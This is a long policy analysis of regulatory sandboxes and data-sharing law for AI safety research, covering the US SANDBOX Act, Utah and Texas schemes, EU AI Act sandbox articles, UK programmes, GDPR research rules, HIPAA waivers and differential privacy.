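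Nabil's criticism carries more weight because he wants regulatory sandboxes to succeed. He directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which is not a natural ally of Public Citizen. He points out that OSTP is not a regulator and lacks enforcement powers and knowledge of particular industries. He also found no clear criteria for admission, which could favour companies with political connections. He proposes that each agency run a sandbox for its own sector, with tests of one to two years. He thinks sandboxes should help regulators learn which rules to change for everybody, and that they learn little from a long private exemption.

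His design would have a drawback for safety research, because the lab's problem involves several agencies and a separate sandbox for each sector would again require it to file several applications. Letting OSTP coordinate the requests, but not overrule a refusal, would keep most of the benefit.

Senator Cruz said in his opening statement at a Senate hearing, published by the committee as *Sen. Cruz: AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, that a sandbox "is NOT a free pass" because people who build or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, including those on consumer protection, contracts and negligence. He added that each agreement must make the participant responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers.

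He is right about statutes and most private lawsuits but wrong about the rules a waiver covers, because a waiver is meant to let its holder do what other companies may not. His point about agreements holds only if an agency has recorded some risks to reduce. He did not address the override in that statement.

### The bill after the 2026 elections

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 10, 2025, the day Cruz introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 2750*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since then, even though Cruz chairs the committee. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for regulatory sandboxes as part of a national AI policy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*. Georgetown University's CSET notes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that these recommendations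 are not binding. Opponents still took the bill seriously in September 2026, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published a report against it, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

The chances of Cruz's bill passing fell sharply on November 3, when Democrats won the Senate (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026). They will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, and a majority in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Cruz would have to reintroduce it without control of the committee.

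Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, could be the next chair. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her October plan for federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and outside audits. Cruz may also have shifted his attention. In September he was working with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar to revive an AI safety bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

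The main House proposal for the most capable models is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would make developers publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to widen incident reporting and may go ahead without her Republican partner. Press accounts describe new duties for developers and do not mention waivers, so the bill is not a successor to Cruz's scheme.

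A law of this kind would still make relief for safety research more urgent. If labs had to open their models to outside auditors, some would have to show controlled biological information to people who may not lawfully see it. Legislators could solve that problem without a sandbox or an override by including a narrow exemption for auditors in the audit law.

### The schemes in Utah and Texas

Companies can already apply for relief from state law. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that signs "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. These agreements relax enforcement of state law, for example by lowering fines or giving a company time to correct a breach before it pays a penalty. Texas created a sandbox in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026.

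| | SANDBOX Act (not passed) | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The federal agency, with an appeal to OSTP | The AI policy office, with the state agencies concerned | The Department of Information Resources, with the state agencies concerned |
| What they can relax | Federal regulations and guidance | Penalties and other enforcement under state law | State laws and regulations, except the AI act's own prohibitions |
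| How long it lasts | Two years, renewable up to ten | 12 months under the 2024 act, with one extension of 12 months | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause |

Utah admits applicants who have the expertise and money to run a test responsibly, a plan to monitor its risks, and a product whose benefits to consumers may outweigh those risks. Texas asks applicants to describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, submit a plan for dealing with harm, and prove that they comply with federal AI law.

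Utah's best-known agreements involve health care. ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers, signed the first. In January 2026 the state announced another with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone. The test could produce useful evidence about safety, although Doctronic is running it on its own product and customers.

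State sandboxes have often struggled to find participants. At least ten states created sandboxes for financial technology, and according to Nabil, several had admitted nobody by late 2021, though Arizona had admitted 11 firms and Hawaii 16. Utah's earlier sandbox for legal services accepted 31 firms within a year, which Nabil attributes to clear eligibility rules, broad access and regulators who stayed involved. Researchers with no product to sell have even less reason to apply than those firms, so a state that wanted them would have to invite them.

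On paper, Utah and Texas are more open to safety research than Cruz's bill. Utah's office must study the risks of AI as well as its benefits, and the Texas act expressly includes research and testing before a system's release. But neither state can relax the federal export regulations, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the Sherman Act. The lab could at most ask Texas to suspend its consumer privacy law, which only the attorney general can enforce, for the conversations of users living in Texas, and it would be quicker to exclude those conversations.

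## Supervised sandboxes in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Utah and Texas relax rules or penalties for the companies in their sandboxes. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, requires sandboxes, but the law still applies in full to the companies inside them. Participants get advice, supervision and protection from fines. Britain has no general AI law, but its government has proposed a sandbox that would change rules for the companies in it.

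The AI Act treats AI mainly as a product safety issue. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties.

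### What participants gain

Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the Act during a sandbox project if the participant keeps to an agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. According to the text on activeMind.legal, this protection also covers any other law whose regulator actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. If a privacy regulator did so, for instance, the participant would face no fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

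Participants remain liable for any damage their experiment causes to other people, and authorities can still order them to correct a fault. The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the condition for avoiding fines mentions only prospective providers, so a company that already sells AI systems should ask the authority to confirm in writing that it is also protected from fines.

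An EU authority therefore cannot suspend a requirement of the Act, whereas a US agency could suspend its own regulation under Senator Cruz's bill. The EU authority can only use its existing discretion, and it must do so to support innovation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. If a requirement is vague, the authority might accept an unusual way of meeting it.

EU governments are willing to go further in other fields. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reported on December 4, 2026 that they had agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. These sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) calls the Commission's proposal for these principles a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.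 But the principles are only a recommendation, so an authority would still need a legal power to grant any exemption.

### From application to exit report

The European Commission adopted common rules for AI sandboxes on November 10, 2026, in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487. *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on the Norwegian EU law tracker Europalov, reproduces the introductory recitals, which explain how the process should work.

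Any provider or prospective provider covered by the Act can apply. According to *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report from newmoney, the system must be new to the market or have changed substantially since its release. Authorities select projects that raise difficult legal questions, give regulators a chance to learn something useful, benefit the public and involve a novel system. A new safety measure can make a system novel, so a company that invented a better safeguard against biological misuse could compete for a place.

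An outside evaluator has no system of its own to enter in the sandbox. It could take part as a provider's partner, and the recitals encourage authorities to involve research laboratories and civil society groups. But it could not use the sandbox to examine a model without the cooperation of the model's maker.

Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing, while authorities may charge large companies the actual cost. Companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, newmoney reports. Under Article 58 of the Act, authorities should decide on each application within three months, and according to the recitals, a rejected applicant may appeal.

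Before testing begins, the authority and the participant agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the project's objectives, the precautions against its risks and the help the authority will provide. The authority then advises the participant and checks whether the precautions work. Data protection regulators supervise any use of personal data, for which Article 59 sets separate conditions.

WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) explains that the authority may temporarily or permanently suspend a test if it reveals a significant risk that nobody can reduce sufficiently. Under the new rules, newmoney reports, authorities must suspend a project if serious and irreparable risks emerge. They must give their reasons to the Commission's AI Office.

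This duty could hinder safety research. Someone testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is looking for a severe risk, and stopping as soon as it appears could leave the fault only partly understood. The sandbox plan would have to distinguish the danger under study from any danger the test creates. For example, it could let researchers continue in a secure facility after a worrying result but require them to stop if the prompts leaked.

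At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the participant's activities, their results and what the authority learned. The participant can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. The authorities that police the market, and the "notified bodies" that assess some products before sale, should count both documents in the participant's favour and speed up their own checks "to a reasonable extent", but neither document certifies that the system complies with the Act.

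This helps a company about to launch a product, but it does less for a researcher who wants to warn others about a fault, because the authority can publish an exit report only if the participant agrees. Even the Commission needs that agreement to read the report.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Some faults appear only when people use a system in their work or daily lives. A sandbox can include a test in these settings if the authority agrees to the test's terms. Article 60 of the EU AI Act also lets providers test certain high-risk systems on the public without joining a sandbox.

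The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last up to six months, and the provider can extend it for another six.

Approval by silence is less worrying here than in Cruz's bill, because the main precautions are in the Act and apply even if nobody has read the plan:

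- Under Article 61, people must give informed consent before they take part. The provider has to explain the purpose, the duration and any likely inconvenience, and participants can leave at any time without giving a reason. Article 60 makes an exception for some police tests that asking for consent would defeat.
- Qualified staff must oversee the test.
- The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
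- The provider must report serious incidents. It must also reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend the test.

These conditions would work well for a trial of hiring software, where a person can reconsider a rejected application. They would not work for the lab with the dangerous prompts, but the lab does not need this kind of approval. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it complies. This does not cover the lab's attempts to persuade a chatbot to help with a weapon, because that is not the chatbot's intended purpose.

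### Which safety research needs a sandbox?

Two exclusions keep much research outside the AI Act. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Other laws still apply to research covered by either exclusion.

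| Research | Does the AI Act restrict it? | What could a sandbox add? |
|---|---|---|
| A university trains a model to deceive people, solely to study deception | No, because of Article 2(6) | Almost nothing |
| A lab attacks its own unreleased model on its own premises | Mostly no, because of Article 2(8) | Advice |
| An outside evaluator attacks a model already on sale | Very little, because most duties fall on the provider | Little, and the evaluator cannot apply alone |
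| A company tries a new safeguard in hiring software on real applicants | Yes | Supervision, advice and protection from fines, though Article 60 offers another route |
| A lab sends dangerous prompts and user conversations to a rival | Hardly, but the GDPR applies to the conversations | Perhaps protection from privacy fines |

The Act requires much of this work for the most capable general-purpose models. Their makers must evaluate them for severe risks and try to defeat their safeguards, so they do not need a sandbox to exempt them from the Act while they do it. In *From Blueprint to Reality*, the Brussels institute FARI reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, describing high-risk systems as the most logical candidates for a sandbox because most of the Act's obligations apply to them.

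The lab's best reason to join is possible protection from privacy fines. To get it, the lab would have to make sharing the conversations part of an approved project to develop an AI system, with a data protection regulator actively supervising. Users could still claim compensation under the GDPR. Joining the sandbox would not change how US export rules or antitrust law apply.

### The 2026 amendments

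Each EU member state originally had until August 2, 2026 to open a national AI sandbox or join one. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended the deadline to August 2, 2027. It came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Its recitals attribute an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time.

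The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that these duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, companies gain little from a sandbox's protection against fines for breaching them, so most would join one for advice.

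The amendments also allow the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, it would cover systems that the office supervises. These include those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a lab could bring its chatbot there. However, the AI Office does not have to open the sandbox, and smaller companies would have priority over a large lab. The law firm CMS, writing before the amendments passed, expected the sandbox to start in 2028.

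A lab might also hesitate to show the AI Office a dangerous fault for fear of a fine. The Commission has been able to fine companies that make general-purpose models since August 2026. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Article 57 concerns AI systems, and it is unclear from the wording whether a participant could still be fined over the underlying model. The AI Office could reassure labs by settling this before it invites applications.

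### Spain's first 12 systems

In August 2025, Spain was the only EU member state with a working AI sandbox, according to *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), a study by a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin. The European Parliamentary Research Service, citing this study, reports that five other states were setting up sandboxes, four intended to and 16 had not announced any plans. Including Spain, these figures account for only 26 of the 27 member states.

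Spain announced a pilot sandbox with the Commission in June 2022 and issued a decree to govern it in November 2023, before the AI Act was final. The sandbox opened in 2025 and began working with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on this early experience.

These guidelines are useful because companies that never entered the sandbox can read them. But they don't show whether the 12 systems became safer or reached the market sooner. They also provide little evidence of how well the protection from fines works, since the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

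This way of learning may make the rules less stable. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) makes this argument about the AI Act, which it describes as a space for perpetual experimentation. If authorities revise their advice after every round of testing, later companies will get better advice, but earlier ones may have relied on advice that is now out of date.

### The United Kingdom: the AI Growth Lab

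The British government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. The lab would temporarily suspend or modify particular rules for companies testing AI products under supervision. If a test went well, the government could make the change permanent for everyone. The government suggested starting with health care, professional services, transport and robots in manufacturing, and asked whether a central body or individual regulators should run the scheme.

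In the EU model, a participant must still obey a badly designed rule, whereas the Growth Lab could change it if Parliament gave ministers new powers. The present scheme is only advisory, so it cannot yet provide evidence about whether changing rules for participants is safe or useful.

The government said in its proposal that it would not relax protections for safety, consumers, fundamental rights, workers or intellectual property. This is sensible for a product trial, but it could exclude the researchers who most need help, because the rules that restrict the lab's prompts are themselves safety protections. To include them, the government would have to allow changes to a safety rule when researchers can guard against the same danger in another way.

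### The United Kingdom: the AI Airlock

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched its AI Airlock in 2024. Companies work with the regulator and health service experts on problems that make AI medical devices hard to assess. The Airlock does not suspend medical device law, and a company still needs the usual approval before selling its product.

The MHRA chose five technologies for the first round in December 2024. One helps write radiology reports, and another monitors how AI tools perform in hospitals. The companies and the regulator examined problems such as false statements in generated text, explaining a system's output to doctors, and detecting faults after a product goes on sale. A second round included seven more technologies.

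Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the MHRA was expanding its use of sandboxes under the Airlock programme and with the National Health Service. The government had also accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on AI in health care, including staged authorisations and closer monitoring after sale.

The Airlock is closer to safety research than the other British scheme is, because each project starts with a safety question that the regulator cannot yet answer. An AI regulator could do the same, for example by inviting several labs to compare methods for detecting when a model hides its abilities during a test. However, the first round was small and mainly explored how to assess AI medical devices, so it cannot show that the programme has reduced harm to patients.

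### Are sandboxes too slow for frontier research?

The European record looks discouraging for anyone hoping to test the newest models in a sandbox. The Commission first proposed AI sandboxes in April 2021, and most countries now have until August 2027 to open one. Labs try to finish an evaluation in weeks, but even Spain took about three years to open its pilot after announcing it.

One counterargument is that countries lacked common rules and trained staff. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted in 2026 that governments had to design sandboxes and recruit and train staff without the Commission's detailed rules. The Commission published a draft only in December 2025 and adopted the final version more than three months after the original deadline for opening the sandboxes. Ahern also identifies capacity, coordination and attracting companies as major challenges.

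This explains much of the delay, but not all of it, since Spain opened its sandbox without the common rules. An established authority with staff and legal powers can plan a much faster opening, as the British financial regulator did. The EU's late start is therefore weak evidence about how quickly its sandboxes will work once they are open.

The procedures are stronger evidence, and they are too slow for an urgent finding. A lab could wait three months for a place and would then have to agree on a plan. Authorities may also admit only as many projects as they can handle. More staff would shorten the queue, but the process would still be too slow for a lab that needs to share its prompts this week.

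A lab could avoid most of the wait, as under Cruz's bill, by applying in advance with a plan that covers a testing method and several versions of a model. The common rules do not clearly rule this out, but they are written for a specific project to develop an AI system. National authorities could settle the question by accepting one such plan as a pilot, and the recitals encourage them to run pilots before the 2027 deadline.

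## Sharing personal data for safety research

A sandbox might spare the lab with the dangerous prompts a privacy fine, but the lab would still need a lawful way to share its users' conversations. The conversations are personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, because the lab can match each one to an account. The GDPR protects users in the EU even if the lab is American.

Removing users' names from the data might not hide who they are. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. New York Times reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly because she had looked up people with her surname and businesses in her town. Chatbot users often reveal more than that, since they explain their circumstances to get a better answer.

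The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, explain that the same data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether each could single someone out by means it is reasonably likely to use, including help from a third party. Data is safely anonymous if nobody could isolate one person's record, link it to other records or infer facts about that person. Data that fails one of these tests needs further analysis. Long, detailed records are generally the easiest to trace to a person.

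The rival lab could probably identify some of the users. Someone seeking a weapon may have tried the same prompts on several chatbots, so the rival could search its own logs for the same words and find the account, and it would have a good safety reason to do so.

### What each recipient would need

- An outside evaluator that only follows the lab's instructions is a "processor" and needs a contract with the lab. The conversations count as personal data for both of them. An independent evaluator can judge the data from its own position, like the research institute in one of the EDPB's examples, which receives hospital records that do not identify patients by themselves.
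- The rival decides for itself how to use the conversations, so it needs its own legal basis if it can identify anyone. The likeliest is a "legitimate interest", which the rival must weigh against the users' rights.
- A government institute in the EU cannot rely on legitimate interest for its official work and needs a task that the law assigns to it. If the institute is outside the EU, the lab must also follow the GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad.

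Conversations about health, religion or politics contain what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which nobody may use without a further exception.

The lab also has to tell users who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice decided that this duty depends on whether the data was personal for the organisation that collected it, at the time of collection. The lab would therefore have to give notice even if the evaluator couldn't identify anyone. It could list safety evaluators and other AI developers as possible recipients in its privacy notice before it had anything to share.

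### Reusing data in an EU sandbox

A company that collected data for one purpose usually needs a justification for using it for another. Article 59 of the EU AI Act provides that justification for companies in a sandbox. The European Commission's *Article 59*, an online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists ten conditions, all of which a project must meet.

| Condition | The lab's project |
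|---|---|
| (a) The system is being developed to protect a substantial public interest in one of five areas, including public safety and health | A filter that detects requests for weapons could qualify; a general chatbot probably could not |
| (b) The data is necessary to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or artificial data would not be enough | Probably fails, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system |
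| (c) The participant watches for high risks to the people in the data and can stop the work | Achievable |
| (d) The data stays in an isolated environment under the prospective provider's control, and only authorised people have access | The evaluator would have to work inside the lab's environment |
| (e) The participant shares the original data only as data protection law allows, and no personal data created in the sandbox leaves it | The lab gains no new right to send conversations to a rival |
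| (f) The work leads to no decisions that affect the people in the data, and does not limit their data protection rights | The lab could not use its results to suspend a user who was seeking a weapon |
| (g) The participant secures the data and deletes it when the project or the retention period ends | Achievable, though nobody could recheck the findings later |
| (h) The participant keeps logs of how it used the data | Achievable |
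| (i) The participant keeps a full description of the training and testing, with the results | Achievable, but a file containing the prompts would itself be dangerous |
| (j) The authority's website carries a short summary of the project | Achievable, because the summary can leave out the prompts |

Studying the dangers of an existing chatbot does not fit these conditions well. Article 59 covers testing, but only of systems being developed for a listed public interest. The weapons filter fits better, but it would have to count as high-risk under condition (b). The lab would also have to explain why artificial conversations built around the same prompts would not be enough.

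Even a project that qualifies gets only a legal basis for reusing the data, which can include sensitive data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 140*, all other duties of data controllers and rights of individuals remain. Article 59 does not rule out other legal grounds, so a lab that does not meet its conditions may still be able to justify the same work under the GDPR.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

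The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a separate provision for finding and correcting bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the provision is in force. A company might need this provision to check, for example, whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people of a particular ethnic origin. The company cannot measure the difference without knowing or estimating who belongs to which group.

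artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* allows providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data to correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must record why they needed the data, limit its reuse, control access to it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI systems, may do the same if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

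Article 4a therefore applies to general-purpose models, whereas Article 59 mostly does not. However, Article 4a covers only bias, and no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. A lab could use it to check its own model for bias but could not give a rival the data to repeat the check. In January 2026, while the provision was still a proposal, EU data protection authorities listed this use of sensitive data among their key concerns, according to Mondaq.

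### When safety work counts as scientific research

The GDPR has more general provisions for research. It treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, if researchers take precautions such as replacing names with codes. It also excuses researchers from some duties, such as informing every person when that would take disproportionate effort. Using sensitive data still requires a basis in EU or national law, or another exception.

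Only "genuinely scientific" research benefits, as the EDPB (2026) explains in draft guidelines from April. EDPB's factsheet lists six factors that help to identify it:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- ethical standards
- results that others can verify, and transparency
- autonomy and independence
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways

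Under the guidelines, private organisations can do scientific research and profit from it (DLA Piper, 2026). A lab's systematic study of how often its model helps with weapons could meet most of the factors, although its safety team would have to show that managers could not suppress an unwelcome result. Sending prompts to a rival so that it can fix its model looks more like a security warning than research. Keeping results secret is also a problem, because outsiders cannot verify them. The lab could partly solve this by letting a few vetted scientists check the full results and publishing only the method.

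In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of research to the GDPR. According to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), the definition includes "technological development and demonstration" and allows research to serve a commercial interest. Some members of the European Parliament have proposed changes confirming that developing and testing AI can be research, while others want to exclude AI development, training or optimisation. Wyber, whose organisation represents researchers, universities and libraries, argues that a definition would give researchers more certainty than case-by-case decisions.

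An exclusion worded that broadly could also cover safety work, such as training a model to deceive in order to study deception. A better boundary would depend on the purpose of the training and what happens to the model afterwards.

The member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU on October 21, 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, they support a definition based on principles, with exemptions from certain duties. An earlier note from the Council's presidency drew those principles partly from the EDPB's guidelines, and they closely resemble the six factors. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomes the progress but asks for a definition that also recognises exploratory research and work to reproduce earlier results. That would help evaluators, who often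 need to repeat a lab's own tests.

Another Council proposal, described in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), would add to the GDPR the principle that coded data can be personal for the sender but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. None of this is law yet. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on November 24 that negotiations could not begin until Parliament adopted its position.

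### How US health researchers work without consent

American medicine has more settled rules for sharing personal data with researchers. Since 2003, hospitals and insurers have had to follow the privacy rule under HIPAA, the law whose penalties regulators suspended for telehealth in 2020. The rule normally requires a patient's written permission before researchers use identifiable records. An institutional review board, which checks the ethics of research on people, can waive this requirement. So can a privacy board, a committee set up for the purpose that must include someone with no ties to the hospital or the research sponsor.

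The board has to find that the research meets three criteria:

1. It poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy. The researchers need an adequate plan to protect identifying details and another to destroy them as early as possible, unless there is a good reason to keep them. They must also promise in writing not to reuse the records or pass them on, apart from narrow exceptions such as official oversight of the study.
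2. The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
3. They could not practicably do it without the identifiable records.

The hospital needs a signed document from the board before it releases any records. The document must name the board, give the date of approval, state that the research meets the criteria, describe the records the researchers need, and state whether the board used its normal or its expedited procedure. The hospital may release only the records described. It still cannot sell them for profit, and patients can later ask for an account of who received their information.

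These criteria would lead to sensible decisions about AI safety research. A board would probably refuse the lab's request to send whole conversations to a rival, because the rival can repair its model with the prompts alone. But it might approve a study of whether a chatbot makes suicidal users worse. Researchers would need the real conversations, and if they asked for consent, the people in the most distress might be the least likely to reply.

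The procedure can also be quick. The chair of a privacy board may approve a request alone if the risk to privacy is minimal, so a board that already knows a lab's methods could conceivably respond within a week.

HIPAA would rarely apply to chatbot companies, because most are not health care providers, insurers, or contractors handling records for them. A legislature would have to create a similar waiver for AI companies. HIPAA often doesn't cover the researcher who receives the records, so the health department may have no power to punish that researcher for breaking the promise. The new law should correct this weakness, and could do so by making the promise directly enforceable against whoever receives the data.

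### Researchers' access to platform data

In the US health system, a hospital may share records with researchers but does not have to. By contrast, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets a national regulator order a very large platform or search engine to give vetted researchers access to internal data. The European Commission designates these services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

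Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to public health or children, or the measures a platform takes against such risks. They must promise to publish their results free of charge.

Applications opened on October 29, 2025. The regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland, has 80 working days to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

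The Commission's early enforcement concerned another part of Article 40, which entitles researchers to data that is already public on a platform. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. These cases suggest that a right to data depends on a regulator willing to punish platforms that refuse access.

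Article 40 would not help the lab share its findings with its rival. The rival's commercial interests would disqualify it, and the duty to publish results is a poor fit for dangerous prompts. An academic evaluator could use Article 40 to get data without the company's goodwill, but only if the Commission had designated the service it wanted to study. A similar law for AI models would have to let researchers report hazardous results confidentially and provide a much faster route for urgent cases.

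### Technical substitutes for sharing the conversations

The simplest substitute is de-identification, which means removing or changing details that identify a person. HIPAA allows two methods. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and most dates, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can ask an expert to confirm that the risk of identification is very small.

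The identifying details in the AI lab's user conversations may be the most important evidence. A user who mentions working in a particular university's virology laboratory is a more credible threat than a curious teenager, but a careful editor would make the laboratory's name one of the first things to delete. The AI lab could replace the name with "a laboratory with suitable equipment", which would keep most of the information about the threat.

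Another approach is to keep the data in one place and let researchers analyse it there. In OpenSAFELY, a British system for studying health records, researchers write their programs using dummy data. The system then runs the programs on the real records, so researchers never need to see a patient's file, and staff check the results before releasing them.

This works best when researchers know what to count. Safety researchers often find a new fault by reading conversations and noticing something odd, which a program written in advance could miss. An AI lab could let an evaluator read conversations in a secure room, but the evaluator would then need a legal basis for seeing the personal data in them. The rival would also have to bring its own model into the room, or take the prompts out, to test them on that model.

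Researchers who need only statistics can use differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It adds random noise to a result so that nobody can learn much about whether any one person is in the data. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

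Here Pr means probability, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

Suppose the lab wants to publish how many users asked for help growing a particular pathogen. The true count is eight if Maria is one of them and seven if she is not. Before publishing, the lab adds a random whole number to the true count. This random number is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and the probability keeps halving with each further step away from 0.

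| Published number | Probability if Maria asked (true number 8) | Probability if she did not (true number 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Every possible result is at most twice as likely in one case as in the other, so e^ε is 2 and ε is about 0.69. If an investigator who knew about all the other users thought there was a 50% chance that Maria had asked, the published number could raise that estimate to at most 67% or lower it to at least 33%.

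This guarantee covers one count in which each user appears once. Each additional count about the same people can double the ratio, so ten counts could allow a ratio of 1,024. The lab would have to limit the number of counts or add more noise to each one.

The noise hardly matters if 8,000 people asked, but it hides rare events. If one person asked, the lab would publish zero or a negative number a third of the time, and if nobody asked, it would publish one or more equally often. A single user close to making a weapon could be the most important fact in the data, and differential privacy is meant to conceal that kind of fact. Tools that summarise conversations in groups can also miss rare events if they discard small groups to protect privacy, as Anthropic's Clio does. These statistics can show whether a known misuse is becoming more common, but a lab still needs people or programs that can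 examine individual conversations to find new kinds of misuse.

### Would a research exception become a training exception?

Privacy advocates fear that companies will use research exceptions to collect training data for their products. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the Commission's definition of research from an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council has since put a definition back.

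They have good reason to worry, because the same conversations can serve both purposes. A company might use them to train a filter that blocks dangerous requests, then use them again to make its chatbot more persuasive. Under the Commission's wording, the company could try to describe either project as technological development that adds to knowledge and also serves a commercial interest.

The Council's position would give companies a more direct route to training data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, a proposed Article 88bis would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI. Max Schrems, a privacy lawyer, called the decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. People could still object to the use of their data, as Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission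 écoute davantage »* notes, but many would never learn that a company had it. If Article 88bis became law, a company that wanted training data would have little reason to pose as a researcher.

A narrow research exception can still be worthwhile if it limits what recipients may do with the data. The health privacy rule and Article 4a already restrict reuse and onward sharing. A legislature could also allow recipients to use safety data only to find or repair a described fault, and prohibit them from training a general-purpose model on it.

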